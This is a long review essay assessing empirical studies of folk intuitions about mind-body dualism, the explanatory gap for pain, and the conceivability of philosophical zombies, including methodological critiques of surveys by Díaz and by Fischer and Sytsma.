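The psychologist Paul Bloom has the best-known explanation of why dualism might come naturally. He proposes that humans evolved one mental system for tracking physical objects and another for understanding the thoughts and goals of agents. Both are innate, but they are not connected at first, so infants treat minds as separable from bodies. The systems become connected as children grow up, but not completely, which in his view is why people of all ages find it easy to believe in ghosts and souls.

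In *Developmental and Cross-Cultural Evidence for Intuitive Dualism* (2013), Chudek, McNamara and colleagues, including Bloom, tested this idea without asking about death. Participants watched an animation about Penny, a pentagon who likes cake. In the last scene, a wall separates her from a cake, and she can't fit through the gap in it. She stops moving, and a small triangle that has been lying nearby comes to life, looks towards the cake and goes through the gap to reach it. The researchers then asked participants to point to Penny. Anyone who pointed to the triangle seemed to think that she had changed bodies.

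About 10% of participants did so when the pentagon moved away from the triangle before stopping. The figure rose to about 70% when the pentagon moved towards the triangle and its eyes vanished and reappeared on the triangle. Transferring a bow tie instead of eyes had no such effect, so participants weren't just following whichever decoration moved. In an earlier scene where nothing suggested a switch, only 4.4% pointed to the wrong object.

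The sample included 180 Canadian children aged two to ten, and 42 children and 38 adults from remote Fijian villages with very little exposure to cartoons. If people learn dualism from Western culture, Canadian children should give more body-switching answers as they get older, and Fijians should give more with more Western-style schooling. Age made no significant difference, and each extra year of schooling lowered a Fijian's odds of giving a body-switching answer by 20%. Chudek and colleagues suggest that schools may teach people how much the mind depends on the brain.

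This is good evidence against a Western origin, though Fijian children could still have picked up ideas about spirits from their own community. It is weaker evidence for survival dualism, because Penny always has a body. A child who follows her from the pentagon to the triangle has to separate her from a particular body, but doesn't have to imagine her without one.

The afterlife studies also fit poorly with Bloom's account of childhood. If children begin as dualists, the youngest should distinguish most sharply between the dead man's mind and his body. In the study by Watson-Jones and colleagues, children aged seven to twelve made no such distinction, averaging 2.25 for psychological processes and 2.19 for biological ones. Only adolescents and adults were more likely to say that psychological processes continue after death. Children readily move Penny into a triangle, but they apparently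 don't conclude that a dead person's memory continues after his heart stops.

### Do people imagine the dead without bodies?

Barlev and Shtulman object that people find it hard to think about a mind without thinking about a body. Shtulman draws much of the evidence from religion, where a disembodied mind should be easiest to find. When he and a colleague gave adults a list of physiological properties and asked which ones God has, Finns attributed 22% of them to God, Americans 35% and Hindus in India 60%. Young children are at least as likely to believe that God eats and grows as that God thinks. Believers in reincarnation look for birthmarks and scars to decide who has returned, and trust these marks more than similarities in personality.

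Adults who have learned a more abstract theology also still think of God as having a body. Barlev and colleagues asked religious believers to judge statements as fast as they could. The believers were slower and made more mistakes on "God can occupy the space inside a boulder" than on the same statement about a church. A person can fit inside a church but not inside a boulder. If people started with the idea of a bodiless mind, the statement about the boulder should be no harder to judge.

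In *Descartes' Mistake*, Hodge (2008) makes a similar argument from funerals and myths. Many cultures have buried their dead with food, armed guards or horses, which a pure mind could not use. In the *Odyssey* the dead can drink blood, and in the Bible the risen Jesus has a body that people can touch. Hodge also notes that Bloom says ghost stories are popular because ghosts violate common sense. It is hard to see how they could if it were already common sense that people are immaterial.

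In *Mind-Body Dualism as Applied to Supernatural Agents*, a 2015 Cognition and Culture blog post, Hodge accepts the results of the afterlife experiments but explains them differently. He argues that people think about the dead the way they think about a living relative in another room. They picture the person somewhere, doing something that matters socially, and give the person whatever body the scene requires. People don't picture Sherlock Holmes digesting his lunch, but that doesn't make him a disembodied mind. Chris Kavanagh objected in the comments that he can imagine dead relatives caring about their family without picturing their bodies, and that reaching another realm usually requires something that can leave the body.

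Hodge's proposal explains the order of the grandmother answers rather well. Loving Bill, wanting to talk to him and hearing his voice are part of being his grandmother, whereas having a working brain is not. His claim that the experiments show people intuitively believe in survival is less convincing, because in most of the 24 countries the most common response was that nothing continues after death.

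There is better evidence that people everywhere distinguish mind from body in some way. Weisman and colleagues asked 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu questions such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. At every site, answers about cognitive abilities such as remembering grouped together, separately from answers about bodily sensations such as hunger. But people can distinguish the mind from the body without thinking that the mind could exist on its own. The sites also differed in whether answers about social and emotional abilities grouped with those about the mind, with those about the body or in a category of their own. This complicates the afterlife results, because love is the state that people most often say continues after death.

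### Which states count as mental?

Some researchers use intuitive dualism to explain the hard problem. *Consciousness isn't "hard"* presents it as a ready explanation of why consciousness seems distinct from the physical. *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* cites afterlife studies among the evidence for intuitive dualism, but adds that people rank the same traits in the opposite order when they think about a replica of someone's body. For afterlife studies to support this explanation, the states people expect to survive death should include the ones that make consciousness puzzling.

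The studies are not well designed to show whether people everywhere expect the mind to survive death, because researchers differ on which states count as mental. In *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs*, Riekki, Lindeman and Lipsanen (2013) used a finer set of categories that originated with Bering and a colleague.

| State | Hoogeveen and colleagues | Watson-Jones and colleagues | Riekki and colleagues |
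|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing or thinking | Mental | Psychological | Epistemic |
| Wanting or wishing | Mental | Not asked | Desire |
| Loving, missing someone or feeling sad | Mental | Psychological | Emotion |
| Hearing | Bodily | Psychological | Perceptual |
| Feeling hungry or sleepy | Bodily | Psychological | Psychobiological |
| A working organ | Bodily | Biological | Biological |

Hoogeveen and colleagues acknowledge that hunger and hearing are mental states, but classify them as bodily because they depend closely on the body. That is a reasonable way to study ideas about death, but it puts a grandmother's hearing in the same class as her brain. Participants' answers didn't fully fit this classification. In most countries, though not in India or China, answers about hearing went together with answers about love and knowledge. The main finding held when the researchers counted hearing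 as mental.

The hard problem depends on a different distinction, between conscious experience and the storage and use of information. Its standard examples are pain, the look of red and the sound of a voice. Knowing someone's favorite food is a poor example, because explaining how a brain stores and uses that fact is one of the easy problems. Love is less clear. It can involve strong feelings, but the question "Does she still love Bill?" isn't about them, since a grandmother still loves her grandson when she is fast asleep.

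In the grandmother study, people were most willing to say that the dead still love, know and want things, which a person can do without feeling anything at that moment. They were less willing to say that the dead can hear, and hardly ever said that they get hungry. If survival intuitions were the source of the hard problem, knowledge should seem harder to explain physically than hunger, but philosophers find hunger harder to explain.

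But the data can't show that people think of sensations as physical. Being hungry means needing food as well as feeling something, so a participant may say that the dead aren't hungry because they don't need food. Hearing Bill's voice is a sensation, but also a way of staying in touch with him. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that people might answer differently if asked about hearing the traffic outside. Questions about pain or the taste of food would be better tests, but neither their six questions nor the fourteen about David include one.

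### One answer sheet, two people

Suppose the churchgoer who expects neuroscience to explain pain and the atheist who thinks it never will both read about Bill's grandmother. They then answer the six original questions and respond to two extra statements about explanation.

| Question or statement | Churchgoer | Atheist |
|---|---|---|
| She still loves Bill | Yes | No |
| She still knows his favorite food | Yes | No |
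| She still wants to talk to him | Yes | No |
| She can still hear his voice | No | No |
| She still has a functioning brain | No | No |
| She can still be hungry | No | No |
| A complete account of the brain would explain why pain hurts | Agree | Disagree |
| A complete account of the brain would explain why red looks as it does | Agree | Disagree |

On the first six lines, the churchgoer scores three out of three for mental states and zero for bodily ones, the largest difference the task allows. She thinks a soul carries a person's knowledge and attachments to heaven but can't hear or feel hunger until God gives it a new body with ears and a stomach. She has survival dualism but no gap intuition, because she thinks pain is something nerves and brains do, sees nothing mysterious about it, and expects scientists to finish explaining it.

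The atheist scores zero for both kinds of state, so he shows no dualism on this task. He is certain that his grandmother's experiences stopped when her brain did. But he also thinks that a neuroscientist could describe every cell involved in a toothache and still not have explained why it hurts. These views are consistent, because knowing that one thing depends on another is different from understanding how. Someone with no idea how a clock works still expects it to stop when the spring breaks.

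The two of them show only that the combinations make sense, not how common they are. Researchers would have to ask the same people both kinds of question to find that out. The grandmother study gives one reason not to assume that the answers would match. Participants also saw seven pictures of two circles, overlapping in some and apart in others, and chose the one that best showed how their own mind and body are related. People who chose circles further apart were no more likely to favor the grandmother's mental states over her bodily ones, and the data were about fourteen times more likely if there was no link than if there was one.

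## Do people think science cannot explain experience?

An atheist has the gap intuition if they think that describing every cell involved in a toothache would not explain why it hurts. The philosopher Joseph Levine (1983) gave this intuition its standard form in *Materialism and Qualia* by contrasting pain with heat. He used water instead of heat in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*.

### Pain and water

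Suppose a chemist explains how H2O molecules attract one another, and why H2O is liquid at room temperature and solid in a freezer. Levine argues that anyone who follows the explanation can't imagine H2O failing to behave like water while the rest of chemistry stays the same, though they can still imagine some other liquid behaving like water.

Suppose a neuroscientist says that pain is the firing of C-fibers, the nerve fibers philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever the physical basis of pain turns out to be. She can explain how a nail in the foot excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibers, whose firing makes the person pull the foot away. Levine accepts this as an explanation of what pain does. But it seems equally easy to imagine either the firing or the pain without the other, because nothing about the firing makes it fit this feeling better than another. Levine thinks people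 can imagine this because an explanation of why the firing feels like pain is missing.

He thinks the cases differ because of what people wanted explained. Before anyone knew what heat was, people knew it by what it did, such as making mercury expand, so an explanation of its effects leaves nothing out. People know pain by its effects but also by how it feels.

Levine writes that, for all anyone knows, pain just is the firing of C-fibers. So a materialist can have the gap intuition, and researchers who ask whether pain is brain activity are not asking whether brain activity explains it.

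A person can also accept that experience has no explanation without being puzzled by it. Physicists do not derive the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity, from any deeper law, and Levine is content to treat it as a brute fact. Someone might accept pain in the same way. Levine finds it odd that brute facts would turn up in something as large and highly organized as a brain, but he admits that he has no theory of when it is reasonable to demand an explanation.

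### "Not yet" and "not in principle"

People who say that science hasn't explained pain may just mean that the research is unfinished, whereas Levine's claim is about what a finished science could explain. Mckilliam (2025) argues that the two standard ways of advancing understanding, testing theories and refining measurements, face serious challenges in consciousness science. Someone persuaded by this might take a position in between, believing that there is a right explanation but doubting that scientists will ever identify it.

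The table shows how people with four different views should respond to three statements.

| View | "Activity in this brain region fully explains pain" | "Science could one day fully explain pain" | "A complete physical account would still not explain why pain hurts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists have explained pain | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| They haven't yet, but they will | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
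| They never will, because they can't get the evidence | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| No physical account could explain it | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

Only people with the view in the bottom row have the gap intuition, and only the last statement distinguishes them from everyone else. The main surveys have relied on statements like the first two.

Whether the gap intuition is correct is a separate question. Baetu (2023), in *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems*, disputes Chalmers's claim that consciousness is special because it is not a matter of performing functions. He replies that many ordinary phenomena have no function in this sense either. For example, the redness of sunburned skin very likely has no further effects on the body, but it is an unmysterious side effect of increased blood flow. He concludes that people's intuitions about what mechanisms can't explain are unreliable.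 Levine could answer that sunburn is like water, since anyone who understands blood and light can see why the skin turns red.

### Which parts of the mind seem hardest to explain?

For *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) recruited 317 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated the statement "Science could one day fully explain ___" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) for 46 psychological phenomena, including falling in love, using language and reaching for objects. Each person then rated the same phenomena on one of six features, such as how complex they are or whether they are unique to humans.

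The more a phenomenon involved "a subjective experience (a feeling of what it is like)" that only the person having it can know, the less participants thought science could explain it. This was the best predictor of their answers, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Complexity made almost no difference (−0.06), so participants weren't simply assuming that complicated things are hard to explain.

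That description combines several ideas. Gottlieb and Lombrozo separated three of them in a second study, with 218 people. The last column of the table shows how much each one contributed with the other two held constant.

| Feature | Correlation with "science could explain it" | Separate contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access: an outsider can guess but can't truly know | −0.73 | −0.46 |
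| Introspection: people can know it by examining their own feelings | −0.69 | −0.32 |
| Subjective experience: there is a "feeling" of what it is like | −0.64 | −0.07 (not significant) |

Chalmers cites the study as evidence that people find phenomena tied to subjective experience and privileged access relatively hard to explain. The simple correlations support him on both. But the feature closest to phenomenal consciousness added almost nothing to the other features in predicting what people found hard to explain, while the feature about what outsiders can know added the most. Participants may have been thinking that scientists can't get at the evidence, rather than that the evidence would leave something out. The three features are so strongly correlated (above 0.70) that it would be unwise to rely heavily on this way of separating them.

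Other influences had nothing to do with the hard problem. Participants were less willing to accept a scientific explanation of abilities they thought make humans exceptional, and of things people consciously control. Gottlieb and Lombrozo contrast acting immorally, which people can control, with having a headache, which they can't. A headache is a clear example of an experience, but these influences should make it seem easier to explain, because people don't choose to have headaches and having them doesn't make humans exceptional.

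### Harder to explain, but not impossible

Sytsma and Ozdemir objected that the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale for the vast majority of phenomena. Participants therefore tended to think that science could one day explain even the phenomena they considered relatively difficult. Gottlieb and Lombrozo found the same tendency when they doubled the list to 92 phenomena. The average rating across the whole list was 4.76 among another 317 people recruited online and 4.83 among 299 Berkeley undergraduates.

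The objection and the original finding are compatible. If people rated science's ability to explain reaching for objects at 6.5, recognizing faces at 5.5 and feeling empathy at 4.5, they would think science could explain all three, but their ratings would still fall as the phenomena became more private. Lowering every rating by three points would leave the correlation with privacy unchanged, but people would then be denying that science could explain any of them. So the correlation can't show whether most people expect science to fail.

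We also can't tell from averages how many people have the intuition. Suppose four people in five give every phenomenon a 6, while the fifth gives feelings a 1 and everything else a 6. Feelings will average 5 and everything else 6, just as they would if everyone gave feelings a 5 and everything else a 6. Yet one person in five in the first group firmly denies that science could explain feelings, while nobody in the second group does. Díaz therefore goes slightly too far in concluding from the above-midpoint averages that most participants agreed, though they probably did.

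Gottlieb and Lombrozo therefore give good evidence that people consider private experiences harder for science to explain than other things the mind does. They don't show that most people, or even many, have the gap intuition.

### Díaz's four studies

In studies published in 2021, Díaz asked Mechanical Turk participants about a single experience, pain, and reported how many accepted each statement. In the first study, they read that neuroscientists had found activity in one brain region, the dorsal posterior insula, during every experience of pain. According to the text, activity towards the back of the region made the pain throbbing, and activity towards the front made it stabbing. Participants also read a matching text about water and H2O.

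| Study | Participants | What they read about pain | Activity fully explains pain | Pain is just that activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 58 | Activity determines how the pain feels | 81% agreed | 79% agreed |
| 1b | 64, in three groups | The same text, its first half, or nothing | 81% agreed | 77% agreed |
| 2a | 60 | Pain is subjective, brain activity is objective, and their relation is controversial | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
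| 2b | 119 | Much the same contrast, with the relation "still debated" | Combined score only | Combined score only |

In Study 1a, participants gave the same average rating, 4.38 out of 6, to the claims that brain activity explains pain and that H2O explains water. Díaz takes this to show that people don't have the gap intuition. But 4.38 is surprisingly low for water, the standard example of a complete explanation. Some participants may have been reluctant to say that anything is "fully" explained, and a question that gets only moderate agreement about water is not a sensitive test of whether pain seems different.

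The sample was also too small to rule out a modest difference. Díaz reports a 96% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, but if this means 0.15 standard deviations, as is usual for such comparisons, the chance with 58 people is only about 20%. Study 1b, with a similar number of people, did find that participants agreed more strongly with the statements about water than with those about pain, although a large majority still accepted the statements about pain. This matches the research by Gottlieb and Lombrozo, in which experience also seemed somewhat harder to explain, but most people thought science could explain it.

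These participants may not have considered Levine's question. If activity at the back of a brain region makes pain throb and activity at the front makes it stab, it seems reasonable to say the activity explains how the pain feels. Levine would ask why activity at the back should make pain throb rather than stab, or feel like anything at all. Nothing in the text raises this question. Díaz acknowledges that there may be better ways to isolate the relevant kind of explanation.

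In Study 2a, agreement that brain activity fully explains pain fell by 34 percentage points, to 47%. The margin of error with 60 people is about 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But the new text also contrasted subjective feelings with objective processes, said that activity "correlates" with the character of pain instead of determining it, and called the issue controversial. Any of these changes could have made participants more doubtful. People who are told that experts disagree have a reason to choose an answer near the middle, even if they have no intuition about consciousness.

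The second text may have planted the intuition, or the first may have suppressed it. The fairest comparison is with the people in Study 1b who read no text. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the people who read about the brain, so that text probably didn't create the high agreement, though each group had only about 20 people. Most people seem not to think of the gap when told that the brain explains pain, but many express doubts once someone points out the contrast. This fits Chalmers's prediction fairly well, since he expects that researchers can draw the intuitions out of ordinary people and doesn't say that everyone will volunteer them.

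### Doubts about the science

Díaz looked at the reasons given by the 26 people in Study 2a who denied that pain is just brain activity. He and two independent coders sorted the reasons into problem intuitions ("I think that pain is more than just neural activity") and problems with the science ("Understanding how the brain works is still at a very elementary level"). They put 15 answers in each category, including four in both.

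The second kind of answer clearly means "not yet", so it's useful to know that so many people gave it. But the numbers are shaky. The coders agreed only 69% of the time for one category and 75% for the other, while two people sorting answers into yes and no at random would agree about half the time. An answer also counted as belonging to a category if just one coder put it there. Díaz warns against drawing strong conclusions from these results.

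The 26 reasons he examined also came only from people who denied that pain is just brain activity, which may have left out some people with the gap intuition. In Study 2a, about 34 people accepted that pain is just brain activity, but only about 28 accepted that the activity fully explains it. At least six people must therefore have accepted the first statement and denied the second, which is the combination Levine considers possible. Some of them may have had the gap intuition without doubting that pain is physical.

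Those six or more people are a small problem for Papineau, who predicts that anyone without the intuition that mind and brain are distinct won't feel an explanatory gap. But they are not yet a counterexample, because they may only have thought that the science was incomplete.

### Four statements about one pain

Study 2b used four statements, two about what pain is and two about what explains it. The table gives the average rating for each on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint.

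| Statement | Subject | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The feeling of pain is just activity in the region | Identity | 4.66 |
| The feeling of pain is a different thing from that activity | Identity | 3.70 |
| The activity fully explains the properties of pain | Explanation | 4.24 |
| The activity cannot explain what it is like to feel pain | Explanation | 4.33 |

Díaz reversed the scores for the first and third statements, so that a higher score always meant a stronger problem intuition, and averaged all four. On this average, 41% of participants scored above the midpoint, 48% below it and 11% exactly on it.

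The combined score hides differences between the statements. On average, participants leaned slightly towards agreeing with the last statement, which is the closest to the gap intuition. They also leaned towards agreeing that the activity fully explains the properties of pain. Perhaps some thought that the "properties" of pain don't include what it is like, or perhaps some tend to agree with whatever they read. After reversal, the two statements about explanation average about 4.05 and the two about identity about 3.52. The difference is in the direction Chalmers guessed, with explanatory intuitions more common than metaphysical ones, though Díaz reports no test of it.

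Combining the statements also makes it hard to see who has the gap intuition. A convinced materialist who feels the gap as strongly as possible would score 7 on both statements about explanation and, after reversal, 1 on both statements about identity. Their combined score would be exactly 4, so they wouldn't be among the 41%.

Díaz combined the answers because a principal component analysis, a method similar to factor analysis, found just one factor. It accounted for 61% of the variation, and all four statements were strongly related to it. This is evidence that people who deny that brain activity explains pain also tend to deny that pain is brain activity. But answers were more strongly correlated between statements worded in the same direction than between statements on the same subject. The correlation was 0.66 between the two statements that favored reduction and 0.53 between the two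 that favored a gap. Statements on the same subject had opposite wording, and their correlations were weaker, at −0.48 for identity and −0.45 for explanation. The single factor may therefore partly reflect how people respond to questionnaires.

Even without this complication, the single factor could not show that all five components belong together. A factor analysis can group only the questions that people answer, and these four were all about the same pain in the same brain region. None of them was about survival after death, zombies, ineffability or intrinsicness.

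### Do the intuitions come from consciousness?

Díaz concludes much more than that the intuitions are uncommon. He argues that they arise from factors unrelated to consciousness, and that consciousness is therefore "not so problematic". A familiar argument about moral dilemmas uses similar reasoning. If people's views on whether to sacrifice one person to save several depend on their mood, we have reason to distrust those views.

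Study 2b tested what might explain the answers. Participants rated whether the findings they had read were "an example of good science" and whether science could discover much more about pain. They also answered four trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the person in second place, as a measure of how much they reflect before answering. Another three questions, about "inward thinking", measured how well acquainted they were with their own experience.

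People who rated the science as good or fairly complete had weaker problem intuitions. Quality had a moderate effect (standardized coefficient −0.35) and completeness a smaller one (−0.18). Neither inward thinking nor reflection made a significant difference. Díaz concludes that people report problem intuitions because they have doubts about the science.

Problem intuitions could also influence how people rate the science. Someone who feels that no brain scan could explain pain may read that pain is brain activity and decide that this is bad science. To address this possibility, Díaz checked whether inward thinking could account for the link between ratings of the science and problem intuitions. It couldn't, but this counts against the possibility only if inward thinking measures acquaintance with experience.

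The three questions come from a test for difficulty in identifying emotions, and include whether "being in touch with emotions is essential" and whether one can feel close to someone in silence. They seem to measure how much people value their emotional life. There is little reason to expect this to affect whether pain seems explicable, since a person who finds talk about emotions tiresome still knows what a toothache feels like.

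A better questionnaire might not solve the problem. If nearly everyone is acquainted with pain to much the same degree, acquaintance can't predict who has the intuition, even if nobody would have the intuition without it. Similarly, oxygen can't predict which houses burn down because every house contains it, but no house would burn without it. Study 2b looks for causes of the differences between people. Chalmers's working assumption is that something nearly universal lies behind the intuitions, and that culture, language and theory account for much of the variation.

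The statements also make doubts about the science look like problem intuitions. A neuroscientist who thinks that pain depends on several brain regions should deny that activity in one region fully explains it, and may well agree that this activity can't explain what pain is like. She would score high on half the measure without thinking that consciousness poses any special problem. Some of the relationship between ratings of the science and problem intuitions therefore probably comes from people who only think that science hasn't explained experience yet. This supports Díaz's suspicion that surveys overcount the gap intuition, but it doesn't show what causes the intuition in people who have it.

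A little evidence goes against the simplest version of his explanation, that people have the intuition because they don't know the science. Gottlieb and Lombrozo found no relationship between how many psychology courses the Berkeley students had taken (four on average) and how much they thought science could explain. This result is only suggestive, because it covers all 92 phenomena together, and many of those are not experiences.

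Even if Díaz were completely right, that would not refute Levine's argument, which depends on whether anyone can see why C-fiber firing should hurt, not on how many people have wondered about it. Chalmers adds that if the intuitions turn out to be rare, it will still be worth explaining why some people have them.

### Who answered, and about what?

The four samples total only 301 people, about 63% of them men, with average ages in the mid-thirties. People who do online tasks for pay may read quickly and agree readily. Díaz gives no breakdown by country or religion, so the percentages are a poor guide to how common the intuition is in any population. The difference between Studies 1a and 2a is more informative than either percentage, because it shows how much people's answers depend on the text.

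Díaz chose pain because he considered it the experience most likely to bring out problem intuitions. He predicts that these intuitions would be even rarer for color, partly because people are more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. His prediction and Chalmers's prediction about color inversion could both be true, since a person can wonder whether someone else's green looks like their red without having an opinion about what brain scans can explain.

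Pain also has a disadvantage, because Reuter reports that many people think of a pain as something in the injured part of the body. Someone who thinks this way might deny that brain activity explains the properties of a pain because the pain is in the foot. That answer would count as a problem intuition, even though the person may think that damaged tissue fully explains pain. Díaz replies that his texts describe felt properties, such as throbbing, and that participants gave similar answers when the statement mentioned "the feeling of pain".

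Sytsma and Ozdemir extended the robot study across cultures, but they did not ask participants whether science can explain pain. Reuter describes a comparison of English and Korean speakers that found no major differences in how they think about pain, but researchers disagree about whether a standard philosophical argument about where pains are can be translated into Mandarin. Anyone repeating Díaz's studies in another language would need to make clear that the statements are about the feeling. It would also be better to ask whether a complete account of the body and brain could explain the feeling than whether activity in one brain region does.

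## Can people conceive of a zombie?

In philosophy, a zombie is a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. It would behave just like the original person, because its brain would work the same way. It would smell roasting coffee and say that it loves the smell. Few if any philosophers think such creatures exist. Philosophers discuss zombies because of an argument against physicalism, the view that everything about a person, including consciousness, is physical.

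### The argument

The first three steps below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, and the last two apply them to physicalism.

1. Zombies are conceivable. (This is the step that rests on an intuition.)
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. So zombies are possible.
4. If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.
5. So physicalism is false.

Saul Kripke illustrated step 4 by imagining that God has created the whole physical universe, down to the last particle. He asked whether God would have to do anything more for people to have experiences. A physicalist must say no, because creating the brains already created the experiences. If a zombie world is possible, the answer is yes.

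Philosophers defend and attack step 2 with general arguments about possibility. To assess step 1, a person has to try to imagine a zombie and look for a contradiction. Chalmers did this in 1996 and found none, though he recognized that one might be hidden.

Whether he succeeded depends on how strictly "conceivable" is defined. A child can learn what π is and what a fraction is without knowing whether π is a fraction (it isn't). If that made it conceivable that π is a fraction, some conceivable things would be impossible and step 2 would be false. A looser standard makes step 1 easier to accept and step 2 harder. Chalmers therefore prefers a strict standard, under which a person must be able to imagine a coherent situation containing a zombie, and the situation must still seem coherent after further thought.

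Chalmers supports the intuition with another story, in which tiny people disable someone's brain and take over its work, one person for each neuron, passing signals by cell phone while the body behaves as before. Many people find it at least an open question whether this system would have experiences. If the question is open, Chalmers argues, it is hard to see why putting the neurons back should settle it.

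Daniel Dennett replies that people who claim to imagine a zombie haven't imagined it thoroughly enough. He thinks consciousness is a huge collection of abilities to take in and use information, so anyone who pictured a creature with all those abilities would be picturing a conscious one. Nigel Thomas asks what a zombie is doing when it says it loves the smell of coffee. It might be lying, mistaken or somehow telling the truth, and he thinks each answer raises a problem for people who say zombies are conceivable.

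### Three judgments that are easy to confuse

Someone can find zombies conceivable without thinking they are possible. Someone can also think zombies are possible without expecting a real duplicate of a person to lack experience. The table shows how four people might answer.

| Person | Is a zombie conceivable? | Is a zombie possible? | Would a real duplicate of you lack experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
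| Dennett | No | No | No |
| A physicalist who rejects step 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes | No |
| A believer who thinks only God can supply the soul that has experiences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chalmers answers no to the last question because he thinks that the laws of nature in our world link brains like ours to experience. A researcher who asked only about a real duplicate would get the same answer from Chalmers and Dennett, who disagree about almost everything else in this debate.

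### Asking people directly

In the *Supplementary Materials for Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma describe the preliminary study in which they asked lay people directly about conceivability. Their 58 participants read about scientists who make exact duplicates of people. The duplicates behave like the originals but lack conscious experiences. Participants then rated two statements: that the story is contradictory, and that "it is conceivable that such duplicates might exist one day".

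People who find a story contradictory shouldn't find it conceivable, so the two ratings should have had a strong negative correlation, but the correlation was almost zero (−0.04). About a quarter of participants were neutral on both statements, 17% agreed with both and 9% disagreed with both. This is why Fischer and Sytsma abandoned direct questions.

The wording may have been the problem, because asking whether something "might exist one day" sounds like asking for a prediction. A participant who found the story coherent but thought scientists would never manage it would disagree with both statements without being confused. So although these two questions failed, lay people may still be able to judge whether a story makes sense.

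### One story, two words

Fischer and Sytsma adapted Chalmers's own account of conceiving for the main experiment in *Zombie Intuitions*. Participants imagined a situation and said what was true in it. Anyone who judged that it contained a physical duplicate with no experience would have conceived of a zombie, even if they could not define "conceivable".

Participants read that scientists of the future scan a person's body and brain and build an exact copy, molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like the original person, but "all is dark inside". One group read about a "zombie" and the other about a "duplicate", but the story was otherwise the same. Participants then rated ten statements about the copy from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). Four of the statements were about experience.

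Fischer and Sytsma recruited people through Google advertisements for a free personality test. The 638 eligible participants were native English speakers raised in North America, aged 16 or over, with little or no training in philosophy. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, denied that the copy has a brain like the original's, or said that it behaves differently, which left 247. For the conceivability test they also excluded people who gave a neutral answer about the brain or the behavior, since conceiving of a zombie means accepting that both are the same. This left 188 people, of whom 93 had read "zombie" and 95 "duplicate".

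The table gives the share of these 188 people who disagreed with each statement.

| Statement about the copy | "Zombie" | "Duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

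Calling the copy a zombie roughly doubled the share of participants who denied it an inner life or sentience. The differences were statistically significant for the first three statements, but only on one-sided tests, which count differences in the predicted direction alone. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08 for the first statement, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The average ratings are stronger evidence. Across the first three statements, the 247 participants' ratings averaged 5.02 for the "duplicate" and 4.20 for the "zombie". Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times.

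The fourth statement contains the phrase philosophers most often use to explain phenomenal consciousness, and people's answers to it were only weakly related to their answers to the other three. When Fischer and Sytsma used a similar statement in a preliminary study, more than half of participants chose the neutral answer, and many of them may not have known what the statement meant.

They concluded that the word "zombie" accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies. They also concluded that most lay people can't conceive of a zombie at all, since only about a fifth denied that the "duplicate" had experiences.

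The exclusion of 61% of eligible participants doesn't explain the effect of the word, which also appeared among the people excluded. Those who failed the attention check rated the "duplicate" 0.65 points higher than the "zombie" on the first three statements. The gap was 0.64 points among those who passed the check but failed the questions about the story, and 0.82 among those who passed both.

The exclusions matter more for the claim that only a fifth can conceive of a zombie. The excluded people rated the "duplicate" between 4 and 4.4 on average, so more of them probably denied it experience. But some of them also denied that it had a normal brain or behaved normally, so they weren't conceiving of a zombie. One in five is not a safe estimate for people in general. The other four fifths include everyone who answered "neither agree nor disagree", so not all of them said that the duplicate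 would have experiences.

### How a word could tip the balance

Fischer and Sytsma explain the effect by linguistic salience bias. When a word has one very common meaning, readers go on drawing conclusions from that meaning even where they know the writer intends another. With "zombie", it would work like this:

1. One meaning dominates. Coders sorted a random sample of sentences from the Corpus of Contemporary American English. Of the uses they could classify, 81% were about the monster from films, 14.5% about a listless person, and 0.3% about the philosophers' zombie.
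2. Readers call the common meaning to mind automatically. Within about a quarter of a second of reading a word, people start thinking of its typical features. For "zombie" these include a rotting body, an appetite for humans, a lifeless face and a lack of experience.
3. To understand the philosophers' meaning, readers have to keep one of these features (no experience) and suppress others (the rotting body, the appetite).
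4. They can't suppress them completely. Features that usually go together remind people of one another, so keeping one in mind keeps the others partly active.
5. The features that remain active influence what readers go on to conclude about the creature.

Readers have reasons both to attribute experience to a zombie and to deny it. Fischer and Sytsma found that people consider it highly plausible that beings with bodies and behavior like ours are conscious. But people also considered a lack of experience as typical of zombies as stiff movement. In some versions of the question, they rated a zombie less likely to be conscious than a geranium. Participants who read "zombie" instead of "duplicate" have the monster in mind, as well as the normal body and behavior and the remark about darkness.

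If the explanation is right, participants who read "zombie" should also attribute other features of film zombies to the copy. They were slightly more inclined to agree that it would have a rotting body and eat humans, though they had just read that its body and behavior were normal. There was no reliable difference in agreement that it would move slowly and have a lifeless face. Fischer and Sytsma's remaining statements were about thoughts, feelings and free will, so the answers may only reflect whether people thought the copy was conscious. Only one of the six statements therefore provides clear evidence that film monsters influenced anyone. The researchers suggest that the effects were small partly because "zombie" is a fairly rare word, with weaker associations than common ones.

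### Did the experiment ask about conceiving?

The Brains Blog hosted a symposium on the paper, with comments by Chalmers, Michelle Liu, Keith Frankish and Edouard Machery and a reply by Fischer and Sytsma.

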